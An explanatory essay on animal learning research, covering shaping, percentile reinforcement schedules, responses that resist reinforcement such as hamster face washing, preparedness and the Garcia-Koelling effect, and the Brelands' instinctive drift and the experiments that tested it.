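But the pigeons were already pecking and only had to peck somewhere else. The pecks could land anywhere along a line, so the experimenters could always find positions slightly closer to the target. A dog learning to fetch has to do a different kind of thing at each stage, and a step that looks small to the trainer may be large for the dog. The experiment gives good reason to try bigger and faster steps than a cautious trainer would, but it doesn't show how big the steps can be before the animal stops responding.

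### Letting the animal's own record set the criterion

A trainer shaping by hand judges moment to moment what the animal can manage. Two trainers may judge differently, and one trainer's patience may vary over the day. A percentile schedule replaces this judgment with a rule. Platt wrote about the method in *Percentile Reinforcement* (1973). Laboratories had used such schedules for two decades by the time Galbicka wrote a primer on them, *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994).

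The rule compares each new response with the animal's own recent responses. The trainer chooses m, the number of recent responses to compare against, and w, the proportion of responses that should earn food. The new response earns food if it exceeds the k-th lowest of the last m, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

With m = 9 and w = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. Suppose a dog's last nine jumps, from lowest to highest, were 31, 34, 35, 38, 40, 41, 43, 46 and 52 centimeters. The eighth lowest is 46, so the next jump earns food if it is higher than 46 centimeters. If the dog jumps 48, it gets food, and 48 replaces the oldest jump in the list. If the oldest jump was 31, the eighth lowest is now 48, so the criterion has risen by two centimeters. If the dog gets tired and jumps lower for a while, the criterion falls too.

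The formula comes from counting the places where a new jump could rank among the earlier ones. With nine earlier jumps there are ten places, from below all of them to above all of them. If the dog's jumping hasn't changed, the new jump is equally likely to land in any of the ten. Two of these places are above the eighth-lowest jump, so the chance of a reward is two in ten, which is the chosen w. In general, a jump earns food if it lands in one of the top m + 1 − k of the m + 1 places. Setting (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1) equal to w and solving for k gives the formula.

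This argument uses only the rank order of the jumps, so it doesn't matter whether they follow a normal curve or what their standard deviation is. The schedule also prevents the worst oversized steps, since the criterion is never far beyond what the animal has recently done. Galbicka argued that in clinics and other settings outside the laboratory, the rule could make training consistent across trainers and occasions while keeping it sensitive to the individual, which he regarded as the hallmark of shaping.

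If m is small, one freak jump can change the criterion a great deal, but if m is large, the criterion lags behind an animal that is improving quickly. An improving animal also earns food with a probability higher than w, because its latest jump is more likely than chance to be among its best, and a tiring one earns food less often. The schedule rewards the top fifth of whatever the animal does, so a dog that isn't getting better will go on being fed at about the same rate. Someone still has to check whether the jumps are approaching the target.

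A percentile schedule also requires responses that can be ranked on a scale. The height of a jump or the force of a peck is easy to rank. Looking at a ball, touching it and knocking it down an alley are harder to put on one scale, although a person watching the pigeon can see at once which is closer to bowling. Sometimes distance can serve as the scale. In one automated experiment, a computer tracked the position of each pigeon's head and fed the bird for moving its head closer and closer to a small spherical region of the box. All three pigeons learned quickly.

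### New behavior, or old behavior rearranged

Skinner compared shaping to sculpting, in which the finished object seems entirely new although no single moment produced it. On this view, a new response has no sudden beginning, but it looks sudden to someone who waits for the finished response before rewarding it, because they have ignored the earlier responses that resembled it. Skinner also thought that the probability of the final response could be zero before shaping.

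The wartime pigeons support him in one respect. When harder pecks were reinforced, the birds came to peck so hard that their beaks became inflamed. Shaping can evidently push a response a long way along a dimension on which it already varies.

Skinner trained a pair of pigeons to play ping-pong in 1950, according to a photograph caption in Smithsonian magazine's *B.F. Skinner*. The birds stood at opposite ends of a table, and one swiped the ball with its beak so that it rolled toward the other. Skinner gave the game as an example of competition, in a line that the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 12* (2022).

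Untrained pigeons don't play ping-pong, but they do swing their heads, peck at small objects and follow moving things with their eyes. Whether the game counts as new behavior depends on how an observer defines a response. Sending a ball across a table to another pigeon is new if a response is defined by its effect, but most of the behavior is old if a response is defined by the movements involved. The training mainly changed which movements the birds combined, and when and where they made them.

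The same is true of some of Skinner's other demonstrations. He explained how to train a pigeon to obey cards printed with PECK and DON'T PECK, by feeding it for pecking the first and turning off the light for half a minute when it pecked the second. The bird makes only ordinary pecks and has learned which card to peck, though it seems to be reading. He also wrote that pigeons, chickens, small dogs and cats had learned to play tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano. An amateur would find the timing and rewards for longer tunes too complicated to manage, so the limit depended as much on the trainer's skill as on the animal's.

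Training can arguably also turn old movements into a new unit. The food follows only a complete swipe that sends the ball the right way, not the smaller movements on their own. If a practiced swipe sped up, slowed down and disappeared as a whole, it would be reasonable to call it one response. The photograph and Skinner's brief remark don't show whether this happened with the ping-pong birds. Finding out would take measurements of how the parts of the swipe change together, ideally before and after training.

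Skinner allowed an exception to his sculptor comparison. A trainer shaping a pigeon to peck a spot can bring its head closer gradually, but the peck itself appears suddenly and fully formed. He suggested that the bird might have gradually learned to peck earlier in life, or that pecking might be an inherited unit, like sneezing in people. He thought such inherited units were rare, at least in vertebrates.

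Later experiments showed that pigeons need little shaping to peck a key. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes one by Brown and Jenkins, who lit a key and then gave pigeons grain whether or not they pecked it. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked the key at least once within 160 trials, and most first did so between the 20th and 40th trial. Control groups that didn't get the light followed by food didn't reliably peck. So when a trainer shapes a pigeon to peck a lit key and feeds it there, the light and food may have produced some of the pecks even without shaping.

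The form of the peck also depends on the reward. Pigeons working for grain peck a key with their beaks open, and open them wider for larger seeds, while pigeons working for water peck with their beaks closed. This happens even when experimenters train the birds by operant conditioning, though the key works just as well with the beak open or closed.

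## Responses that are emitted but hard to reinforce

A trainer can only reinforce a response that occurs, but some responses occur often and still barely increase when food follows them. Washing and scratching are the best-known examples. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed this decades before Skinner built his lever box.

### Cats that licked their way out

Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed their escapes. To open most of the boxes, a cat had to work a mechanism such as a wire loop, a button or a lever. Every cat he tested on those three mechanisms learned to get out, but five of the eight he tested on a thumb latch did not.

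In one box, Thorndike instead let four cats out when they licked themselves and three others when they scratched themselves. These cats learned too, as did a chick that he released whenever it pecked at its feathers. But once a cat had learned the response, it licked or scratched less and less vigorously. Licking became a quick turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue, and scratching became a brief wave of the paw.

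The cats may have licked feebly partly to save effort, since Thorndike could accept a feeble lick, whereas a latch opens only if the cat pushes it far enough. But saving effort does not explain what happened when he sometimes kept the door shut after a feeble lick. The cat did not immediately lick again, although a cat that pressed a latch without success would press it again. Thorndike wrote that he did not know why.

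He did consider how often an act occurs naturally. He reasoned that if a cat's first few successes come 40 seconds apart, their effects can add up, but if they come five minutes apart, the effect of one may nearly wear off before the next. He thought this mattered less than how closely the cat attended to what it was doing. To test whether a response is hard to train only because it is rare, an experimenter has to measure how often it occurs before training starts.

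### Hamsters washing their faces

In studies published in 1973 and 1975, Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, put hungry golden hamsters in an unfamiliar open area and gave each one food for a particular action. Food strengthened digging, pressing a bar, scrabbling at a wall with the forepaws, and "open rearing", which is standing on the hind legs without touching a wall. It had little or no effect on face washing, scratching with a hind leg, or scent marking, in which a hamster presses a gland on its flank against a surface.

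Hunger and unfamiliar surroundings both make hamsters groom less, so the experiments may have put face washing at a disadvantage. Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, removed both conditions by testing hamsters in their home cages, where they already had plenty to eat. She rewarded them with sunflower seeds, which hamsters like to hoard. Free seeds did not change how often the animals reared, scrabbled or washed their faces, so any difference between these three actions during training would come from making the seeds depend on them.

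Twelve hamsters took part, four each for rearing, scrabbling and face washing. A hamster earned a seed each time it spent about a second on its action, and the required time rose once it earned 50 seeds in a 20-minute session. Rearing and scrabbling increased sharply and immediately, and hamsters trained on them routinely earned 90 to 100 seeds or more in a session. Face washing increased only slightly and gradually, and three of the four hamsters trained on it were still on the one-second requirement after nine sessions.

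Operant level, the rate of an action before reinforcement, does not explain the difference. Before the seeds depended on any action, the hamsters scrabbled about as often as they washed their faces, and reared more often. With training, scrabbling rose much as rearing did, while face washing lagged. The groups were small, and one hamster in the scrabbling group hardly scrabbled for four sessions and ended up sleeping in its nest. But after the first session of training, every hamster in the rearing group spent more time rearing than any in the face-washing group spent washing its face.

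The face washers had learned something, however. Their washes became shorter, until many lasted less than the one second required to earn a seed, and a hamster standing near the feeder would make several in a row to earn one. On the first day after the seeds stopped, the washes were still shorter than they had been before training, so the hamsters were not just breaking off to eat. Thorndike saw something similar in his cats. Shettleworth suggested that starting to wash had become a signal for food and that expecting food cut the washing short, but she did not claim that this was the whole explanation.

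Delayed reward is another possible reason. At first the hamsters rewarded for washing were slow to stop and collect a seed, so they got the reward later than the other groups did, which could have slowed their learning. But they eventually collected seeds as promptly as the other groups had at the start of training, and they still did not wash much more.

### Wetting the hamsters

Shettleworth repeated the experiment with strips of nest paper as the reward. Hamsters that had to rear or scrabble generally collected 50 or more strips a session. Those that had to wash their faces averaged fewer than five, although they had been collecting 20 to 30 when the paper was free. They showed no sign in their washing that they had connected it with the paper.

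This time a low operant level was a serious possibility. Getting paper seems to make a hamster want more, so one that seldom earns any may lose interest. Hamsters also tend to wash in the nest, which was at the far end of the cage from the dispenser.

Shettleworth therefore sprayed five hamsters with mist from a houseplant sprayer, once at the start of each session and then every five minutes. The spray made them wash their faces much more, which raised the operant level into the range where rearing and scrabbling had started. Giving them paper only for washing still did not raise the total time they spent washing. Two of the five learned to stop washing and collect the paper quickly, but they did most of their washing just after she had sprayed them.

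The result is tentative. Only five animals took part, and the spray itself may have interfered, since wet hamsters collected fewer free strips. Shettleworth left open the possibility that paper can reinforce face washing, and thought it might be a stronger reward for hamsters that were cold, pregnant or without a nest.

Earlier work with other species had been more successful. Konorski had reviewed experiments in which trainers used a stimulus to make dogs and cats groom, fed them for it, and found that they later groomed without the stimulus. When Shettleworth left out the spray on alternate sessions, her hamsters tended to wash less. Grooming can therefore be trained in some animals and circumstances, but making it more frequent at the start was not enough to train these hamsters.

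### Rats that run but are slow to press

Face washing does respond to some consequences. In a separate study, Shettleworth found that punishment affected face washing and scrabbling more than it affected rearing. How easily an action changes therefore depends on the consequence as well as on the action.

Lever pressing shows the same dependence. Food strengthens it easily, but rats are slow to learn to press a lever to avoid an electric shock, though they quickly learn to avoid the shock by running away from the place where it occurs. In 1970 the American psychologist Robert Bolles proposed that fear narrows a rat's behavior to a few innate responses, chiefly freezing and fleeing, whereas a hungry rat exploring a box tries a wider range. He called these innate responses species-specific defense reactions. Running away is one of them but pressing a lever is not, and a rat that freezes in fear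 won't press the lever by accident.

This explanation still depends partly on operant level, since fear makes pressing rarer. It also implies that a trainer could speed up learning by discouraging the wrong defense reaction. Some researchers later tried this while teaching animals to jump a hurdle to escape a signal they had learned to fear. They punished some of the animals for staying still on one trial at the start, and those animals then did significantly better than the unpunished ones.

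An animal may also learn what a response achieves and still not perform it often. Shettleworth cited a 1972 study by Black and Young, whose rats learned to drink water to avoid shock but drank at a high rate only when they were thirsty or the water was sweet, conditions that normally make rats drink.

Sticklebacks, small fish whose males glue their nests together with a secretion from their kidneys, provide similar evidence. In *Cognition in Sticklebacks*, Sevenster and Van Roosmalen (1985) asked whether a reinforcer could change the rate of any activity in the fish's repertoire. Showing a fish a ripe female for ten seconds was highly effective at making it swim through a ring more often. The experimenters also made the sight of a female depend on gluing, and concluded that the fish had learned this contingency, regardless of any effect on how often they glued. So if an animal's rate of responding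 hardly changes, that is only weak evidence that it has learned nothing.

### Preparedness and the charge of circularity

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed a general way to describe such differences. As he later summarized it (Seligman 1980), evolution has prepared organisms to associate some events with each other, left them unprepared to associate others, and made them "contraprepared" to associate still others. The idea challenged the assumptions that animals can associate any two events equally well and that the same laws govern all learning.

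The claim that hamsters are contraprepared to connect face washing with food may only restate the results. If the only evidence for it is that food hardly strengthens face washing, it doesn't explain why food has so little effect. Shettleworth raised much the same problem about calling grooming "involuntary", which she described as little more than a label for its unusual response to reinforcement.

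Preparedness can escape this charge in the same way as reinforcement, if a measurement made in one situation predicts what will happen in another.

Bolles's explanation does fairly well on this test, because a researcher can watch what a frightened rat does before training it to avoid anything. A researcher can similarly watch how hunger changes an animal's behavior before training it with food. In Shettleworth's earlier studies, food strengthened the actions that hunger made more frequent and barely changed the ones that hunger suppressed. She considered whether the strengthened actions were the hamster's natural ways of looking for food. If so, a researcher could predict the results of training from a hungry hamster's untrained behavior.

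But the sunflower seed and nest paper experiments make that explanation less convincing. The hamsters weren't hungry, and there is no obvious reason why food-seeking actions should suit earning paper, yet rearing and scrabbling again increased while face washing did not. Hunger may predict which actions are easy to train without being the reason they are easy to train. Only three actions were tested in all these experiments, so even the prediction has limited support.

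The timing of a behavior between meals might also indicate how easily it can be reinforced. In *Behavioral adaptation to fixed-interval and fixed-time food delivery in golden hamsters*, Anderson and Shettleworth (1977) gave hungry hamsters food every 30 seconds, either for pressing a lever or for free. As with Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, some activities became more likely as the next food approached and others peaked earlier. Since free food is enough to produce this pattern, a researcher could sort a hamster's activities by their timing before trying to reinforce any of them, then check whether those that increase toward mealtime are easier to train.

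The strongest evidence for preparedness comes from what rats learn about tastes. In 1966 John Garcia and his colleague Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off lights and noise when they licked it. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others foot shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste much more than the lights and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) explained that this reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If tastes were simply easier to learn about, the shocked rats should also have learned more about the taste. If illness were simply a stronger punishment, the ill rats should also have learned more about the lights and noise. What rats learn therefore depends on the combination of cue and consequence.

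Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, and critics suggested that the rats might not have learned an association. Illness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and shock might make it wary of new sights and sounds. Miller and Domjan found that both effects existed but were brief. For example, a shock immediately before the test made rats more wary of a new light or noise, but a shock five minutes earlier did not.

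They then ran an experiment whose results this wariness could not explain. Rats licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then received either an injection that made them ill or a foot shock. The next day they received the other one, so all of these rats had experienced both illness and shock. Four days after that, the experimenters let them choose between the same spout and plain water. Rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and the taste if illness had. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

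The result carried over to other behavior in a further experiment, in which Miller removed the spout and measured how long rats spent near where it had been. Rats that had learned to avoid a taste through illness also stayed away from the place, while rats that had become ill after seeing a light did not. Domjan relied mainly on work from his own laboratory, since no other researcher had addressed these control problems. He also noted that, under very different conditions, rats can learn to avoid a taste that comes before a shock, so a contraprepared association can still be learned.

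These experiments make preparedness much more than a restatement, but they mainly concern which signals animals connect with which outcomes, so they do not show that preparedness explains the face washing. Shettleworth found that food, seeds and paper all strengthened rearing and scrabbling more than face washing, with no reversal like the one Garcia and Koelling found. Face washing may just be hard to strengthen with any reward. A reward that strengthened it more than scrabbling would be better evidence that the combination of response and reward matters here too.

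### Absent, hard to strengthen, or displaced

Training can fail because the response never occurs, or occurs too rarely for the trainer to reward it. It can also fail because the response occurs but is hard to strengthen, as face washing was in the hamsters. Sometimes reward strengthens the response at first but other behavior later displaces it, as happened with some animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained commercially.

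Staddon and Simmelhag distinguished the origins of behavior from the effects of reward, which suggests different remedies for different failures. If the animal never makes the response, shaping or prompting may help produce it. If the response already occurs often, producing more of it may not help, as the wet hamsters showed, and the trainer may do better to change the reward or the animal's condition. If reward strengthens the response but other behavior then displaces it, the trainer has to find out both where the new behavior came from and why reward did not eliminate it.

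Trainers can distinguish an absent response from one that is hard to strengthen by counting how often it occurs before training, provided they count under the conditions of training. A rat that presses a lever several times an hour when calm may not press it at all when it expects a shock. Trainers will see another behavior displace the response only if they keep recording after the animal has learned it. A response can also weaken without being displaced. Thorndike's cats learned to lick, and their licks then became smaller and less vigorous, but he described no other behavior taking over.

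## What the Brelands saw when trained animals went back to instinct

Some of the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained learned a task and performed it well, but then began to mix in other behavior that delayed their food or made them lose it.

Keller Breland was in the flour mill when Skinner taught the pigeon to bowl. In 1947 he and his wife Marian, who had also studied under Skinner, founded Animal Behavior Enterprises. They wanted to show that laboratory methods could train animals commercially and with less punishment. According to CattleDog Publishing, an animal-training publisher, Animal Behavior Enterprises trained up to 1,000 animals on some days. It supplied them to zoos, museums, department stores, fairs and television commercials.

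In their first report to other psychologists, in 1951, the Brelands said that laboratory principles could control behavior outside the laboratory across much of the animal kingdom. Ten years later, in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, whose title plays on Skinner's *The Behavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) called that report "wholly affirmative and optimistic". By then they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, porpoises and whales, and their business covered its costs. But some trained performances kept breaking down, and the paper describes five cases in detail.

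### Chickens, a raccoon and pigs

In the first case, the Brelands tried to get chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to earn food. More than half started scratching the platform vigorously, and about another quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. The scratching became more persistent as the Brelands lengthened the wait, so they built a different exhibit around it. A bantam chicken pulled a rubber loop that started a four-note tune, then stepped onto a disc and scratched round and round for 15 seconds, as if dancing to a jukebox. The bird's weight on the disc was enough to run the timer, so it didn't need to scratch at all. At two scratches a second, a chicken made about 30 scratches for each feeding, and it could make more than 10,000 in a three-hour working day.

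The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank. It quickly learned to pick up a coin for food. When they added a metal box and fed the raccoon only for dropping the coin inside, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins for each feeding. The raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box, and it did this more and more, although the rubbing brought no food. The Brelands gave up on the exhibit. They reportedly had no such trouble teaching raccoons to put a basketball into a basket, perhaps because a raccoon can't easily rub something so large.

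In the third exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a 16-inch slide, the chicken knocked it off the end to a customer with one or two pecks, and the chicken then got food. Most chickens learned this quickly, but about 20% failed. After a few correct deliveries, these birds began to grab the capsules, drag them backward into the cage and pound them on the floor. They got no food for this, yet some did it with more than half of their capsules. The problem almost always started after the capsules began to roll. Earlier in training, when a person put each capsule in place by hand, the birds had just pecked it.

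Another chicken played baseball from a cage about four feet long. It pulled a loop to swing a small bat, and if the ball got past the toy fielders to the back fence, food arrived at the other end of the cage. Well-trained birds did this reliably until the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs. The chickens then jumped onto the field, chased the ball and pecked it in every direction, sometimes onto the floor, so the Brelands had to put the cage back. The birds had never been able to reach the ball before, and chasing it never brought food.

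The pigs had a task like the raccoon's. Each pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for one feeding. At first a pig eagerly carried each coin to the bank and deposited it neatly. After some weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root it along with its snout, pick it up, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, so they made it much hungrier, but the rooting continued to increase. Eventually the pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

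### The marks of instinctive drift

The Brelands called this instinctive drift, which they summarized as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior." They proposed that when an animal has a strong instinctive behavior similar to the trained response, continued practice shifts its behavior from the trained response toward the instinctive one, even when this delays the food or prevents the animal from getting it.

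Instinctive drift differs from an ordinary failure to learn because the animal has already earned food with the trained response. The instinctive behavior then increases with practice, although one would expect the performance to become smoother. This behavior takes more effort than the task requires, which conflicts with the idea that animals settle on the easiest way to get a reward. It also means the animal gets its food later or not at all.

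The new behavior resembles the way the species gets food in nature. Chickens scratch the ground before eating and hammer at seed pods and insects, and pigs root for food with their snouts. The Brelands suggested that a raccoon's rubbing might help it remove a crayfish's shell. They reported that hunger makes drift worse, even though a hungrier animal has more reason to finish the task quickly.

Only the pigs showed all of these features, so the full definition rests mostly on them, though the other cases are similar. The dancing chickens lost no food by scratching, and the Brelands accepted that Skinner might explain the scratching as superstition, his term for behavior that reward strengthens by coincidence. The baseball chickens chased the ball as soon as they could reach it, so the change was not gradual. The raccoon's trouble started when the Brelands first introduced the box, before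 the animal had mastered the whole task.

The Brelands mentioned other failures more briefly. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to handle. Hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards, cats would not leave the feeder, and rabbits would not go to it. The Brelands also found it hard to train many species to make sounds for food. This is more like Shettleworth's difficulty with face washing than drift, because drift happens after an animal has learned a behavior.

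### Three assumptions about learning

The Brelands blamed these failures on three unstated assumptions that they thought behaviorists had made: that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species are unimportant, and that an experimenter can condition any response to any stimulus about equally well. After 14 years of training animals, the Brelands concluded that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and how it lives in the wild.

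Skinner may not have held all three assumptions. He had written that the strength of an operant cannot begin at zero, so he did not regard an untrained rat as completely blank. University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences*, a teaching page about the Brelands' work, notes that his 1938 book seemed to treat all animals alike in operant conditioning, but that he later denied implying this. The third assumption has held up worst. Later work by Garcia and Koelling on taste and illness, and by Shettleworth on face washing, counts against it.

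Laboratory tasks may also have made instinctive drift harder to notice. Timberlake (2001) wrote that American psychologists hoped to find general laws of learning, so they set animals artificial problems using stimuli and responses that were not an obvious part of the animals' instinctive repertoire. The Brelands, by contrast, had to make exhibits that people would pay to see, and often gave animals objects to carry, peck or release.

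### How good the evidence is

The Brelands argued that the failures were too obvious to need statistics. They have a point about the pigs, since carrying four coins six feet, one at a time, takes less than 50 feet of walking, and ten minutes is far too long for that. The Brelands also had little reason to want this result, because they lost exhibits because of it and it contradicted what they had learned from Skinner.

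The Brelands chose their examples "more or less at random" from a larger number of failures that they did not count. They published no records for individual animals and had no comparison groups. A pig that had never earned food with a coin might root at one too, and without observing such pigs, we can't tell how much of the rooting came from the training.

Accidental reinforcement is another possible explanation. A pig that rooted a coin still took it to the bank eventually, so the food that followed might have strengthened rooting as one step in a longer sequence, even though the rule did not require it. The chickens that dragged capsules into their cages are harder to explain this way, because those capsules brought no food. Their behavior also changed when the capsules began to roll, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Brelands' report. But the Brelands taught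 the birds to pull the loop at the same stage, so movement was not the only thing that changed.

The Brelands' evidence is weakest for the claim that hunger made the drift worse. They gave details only for the pigs, whose rooting was already getting worse every week. Slow pigs also earned less food, so their hunger was partly a result of the drift. To test the claim, the Brelands would have needed to compare hungry pigs with well-fed pigs that had practiced just as long.

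### Rats with ball bearings

In *A study of misbehavior*, Boakes, Poli and colleagues (1978) studied the problem in the laboratory. They trained rats to obtain a ball bearing and drop it into a hole for food or water. As the Brelands would have expected, many rats were slow to give up the bearing and often tried to chew it first.

The rats tended to take longer to deliver the bearing when working for food than for water. A clumsy rat should be slow whichever reward it is working for, so clumsiness probably doesn't explain the difference. Delivery also took longer when the experimenters replaced the steel bearings with nylon balls, which may have been easier to chew. Boakes and his colleagues thought two contingencies were competing. The ball signaled food, which encouraged the rat to treat it like food, but the reward depended on letting it go.

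The experimenters also tested the Brelands' claim about hunger. They varied how long the rats went without food or water and how much food or water the rats got before a session. Neither had a detectable effect on delivery time. Both had evidently changed the rats' motivation, because other measures of performance did change. Pigs rooting coins may differ from rats chewing ball bearings, but this result is a good reason not to treat worsening with hunger as a defining feature of drift.

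The same rats took part in four experiments, so habits from one could have affected the next. A final experiment with previously untrained rats gave similar results, which makes this less of a concern.

Nobody had reported the problem in earlier laboratory work with tokens, objects that an animal can exchange for a reward. *Token Reinforcement*, a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, describes how Malagodi and colleagues trained rats in the 1960s and 1970s to press a lever for marbles they could exchange for food. Researchers would probably have noticed rats chewing the marbles, and Boakes and his colleagues could not explain why nobody had reported it.

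Later experiments addressed the possibility that trainers accidentally reward misbehavior. A computer program rewarded rats for steps toward depositing a ball bearing, following rules based on ordinary shaping. In the first experiment 8 of 10 rats learned the task, and in the second all 5 did. The rats still handled and chewed the bearings excessively, even though those responses earned less reward. That makes careless training a less likely explanation for the Brelands' results, at least where the animal had to deposit an object.

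In 1982 Timberlake, Wahl and King studied what rats do with a rolling ball bearing that signals food. *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey* (Timberlake and Washburne, 1989) summarized this and related work. Laboratory rats that had never hunted would chase the bearing, seize it, carry it, bite it and turn it in their forepaws, much as rats do with insects. They approached and touched the bearing more often after experimenters paired it with food, even when getting the food did not depend on doing so. So at least some of the behavior that spoils a trained performance can appear without training.

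Timberlake and Melcer later found that previous poisoning could stop rats from eating but not from attacking the bearing. Like the hunger result, this suggests that an animal's handling of an object that signals food does not closely follow its appetite.

### Seven more rodent species

If animals drift toward the way their species gets food, different species should treat the same ball bearing differently. Timberlake and Washburne tested this with seven rodent species, ranked by how much animal prey each eats in the wild. They first dropped a live cricket into the home cages of six adults of each species, almost none of which had met live prey before. Grasshopper mice, the most carnivorous species, took about nine seconds on average to start eating the cricket. None of the cotton rats, which ranked last, killed one within ten minutes.

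They then used four animals of each species with no experience of prey and rolled ten small ball bearings a day through a box, each taking 3.7 seconds to cross. For the first four days, no food followed. For the next ten test days, a pellet arrived as each bearing left the box, whatever the animal did. For 12 days after that, the animal got a pellet only if it touched the bearing, and for the last 14 days they again gave no food. The observer did not know what each species ate in the wild.

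| Species, from most to least carnivorous | Killed the cricket | Touched the bearing, no food yet | Food followed every bearing | Food only for touching | No food again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 35% |
| California mouse | 100% | 15% | 10% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
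| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Cotton rat | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for touching come from the last three days of each stage. When touching earned food, the four more carnivorous species touched the bearing far more often, but the other three species' rate barely changed. The animals also handled the bearing much as they handled crickets. For example, deer mice approached both slowly, with squinted eyes and wrinkled noses, then pounced with both paws and bit. There were exceptions, such as grasshopper mice, which usually caught a moving cricket with their paws but picked up the bearing in their mouths.

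The stage in which food followed every bearing was the closest to the rat experiments, but its results differed from theirs. None of the species touched the bearing consistently more often. Most went to the food tray instead, and in six of the seven species the animals had their heads in the tray on more than half of the trials. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that the bearings might have come too close together, or been too large and heavy to seem like suitable prey. If so, whether an animal treats a signal for food as prey depends on details of the signal as well as on the species.

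Each group was small, and the comparison between species is correlational. The cotton rats may have been afraid, since they rarely moved or ate once bearings or crickets appeared. But fear cannot explain the whole pattern, because gerbils and spiny mice were among the most active animals in the box and mostly ignored the bearing, while deer mice moved cautiously at first and later touched it often.

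The test supports the Brelands' claim that intruding behavior resembles natural feeding. It does not show drift, because these animals had no established task to abandon and never lost food by touching the bearing.

### Reception, and how common drift is

Keller Breland died in 1965. Marian later married Robert Bailey, another animal trainer, and became Marian Breland Bailey. In a 2001 interview for CattleDog Publishing, she called the reaction to the paper "dramatic". Biologists and anthropologists took it up, along with psychologists who had been waiting for someone to pay attention to species differences again.

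Many behavior analysts, who study behavior in Skinner's tradition, thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. Bailey said this was a misunderstanding, and that they had only wanted people to look at what other animals were doing. She thought her first husband's outspokenness might have contributed to it. Skinner had at first taken the paper the same way, she recalled, but "we made up with him." The misunderstanding had some basis in the paper, where the Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", although they also said that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques.

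It is hard to say how often trained animals drift. The Brelands found their failures "disconcertingly frequent" but gave no overall rate, and they gave figures for only two exhibits, the chickens on the platform and the chickens with the capsules. They reported rooting in pig after pig, while the University of Central Arkansas page attributes it to some of the pigs.

Even the capsule figure is uncertain. The Brelands wrote that about 20% of the chickens failed, but also that most chickens started grabbing and shaking the capsules once they rolled. They may have meant most of the birds that failed, or they may have meant that many birds grabbed the capsules at first but later stopped.

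Animal Behavior Enterprises went on to train more than 15,000 animals of 140 species over 47 years, but its failure rate would not apply to trained animals in general, because the company often chose tasks that its animals were already inclined to do. At the IQ Zoo, its theme park, a duck seemed to play the guitar by dabbling over the strings, as ducks do when they feed. A duck that gets food for dabbling has little reason to drift, so the company's failure rate would depend heavily on how well the Brelands matched each animal to its task.

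## Why trained animals drift

Breland and Breland named and described drift but did not explain how an animal comes to handle an object in a way that delays its own food. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and nearly all of them could explain why a pig roots a coin. Experimenters can tell them apart by controlling exactly when food arrives and what the animal loses by touching the signal for food. Most of this work used pigeons in a box with a hopper that lifts grain into reach for a few seconds at a time.

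### Superstition

In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons five seconds of access to grain every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird soon developed a fixed routine. *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) lists turning, hopping, swinging the head like a pendulum and thrusting it into an upper corner of the box.

Skinner attributed the birds' routines to coincidence. A bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the food hopper came up. If the wait is short, it will probably be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the routine further. The same process could strengthen rooting in a pig, because a pig that roots its coins still gets food once they reach the bank.

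If coincidence picks the routine, birds should differ from one another, and each routine should be something that food has often followed. Staddon and Simmelhag could check both points because an observer recorded what their birds did in each second between meals. Four pigeons received grain 64 times a session, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged about eight. In the first few sessions, three of the four kept their heads in the food magazine more than they did anything else. Food also arrived during this behavior more often than during any other, so Skinner's loop should have maintained it. Instead it stopped abruptly, and the birds began to peck the wall around the magazine just before food. One of them switched in its eighth session, having pecked in none of the first seven. Each bird that started pecking before food continued for the rest of its training, which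 lasted between 45 and 140 sessions.

Staddon and Simmelhag also put two of the birds on a schedule that delivered food only after they pecked a key. The pattern of behavior between meals hardly changed. The researchers suggested that in experiments of this type the contingency may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, and have much less effect on how or how often it pecks.

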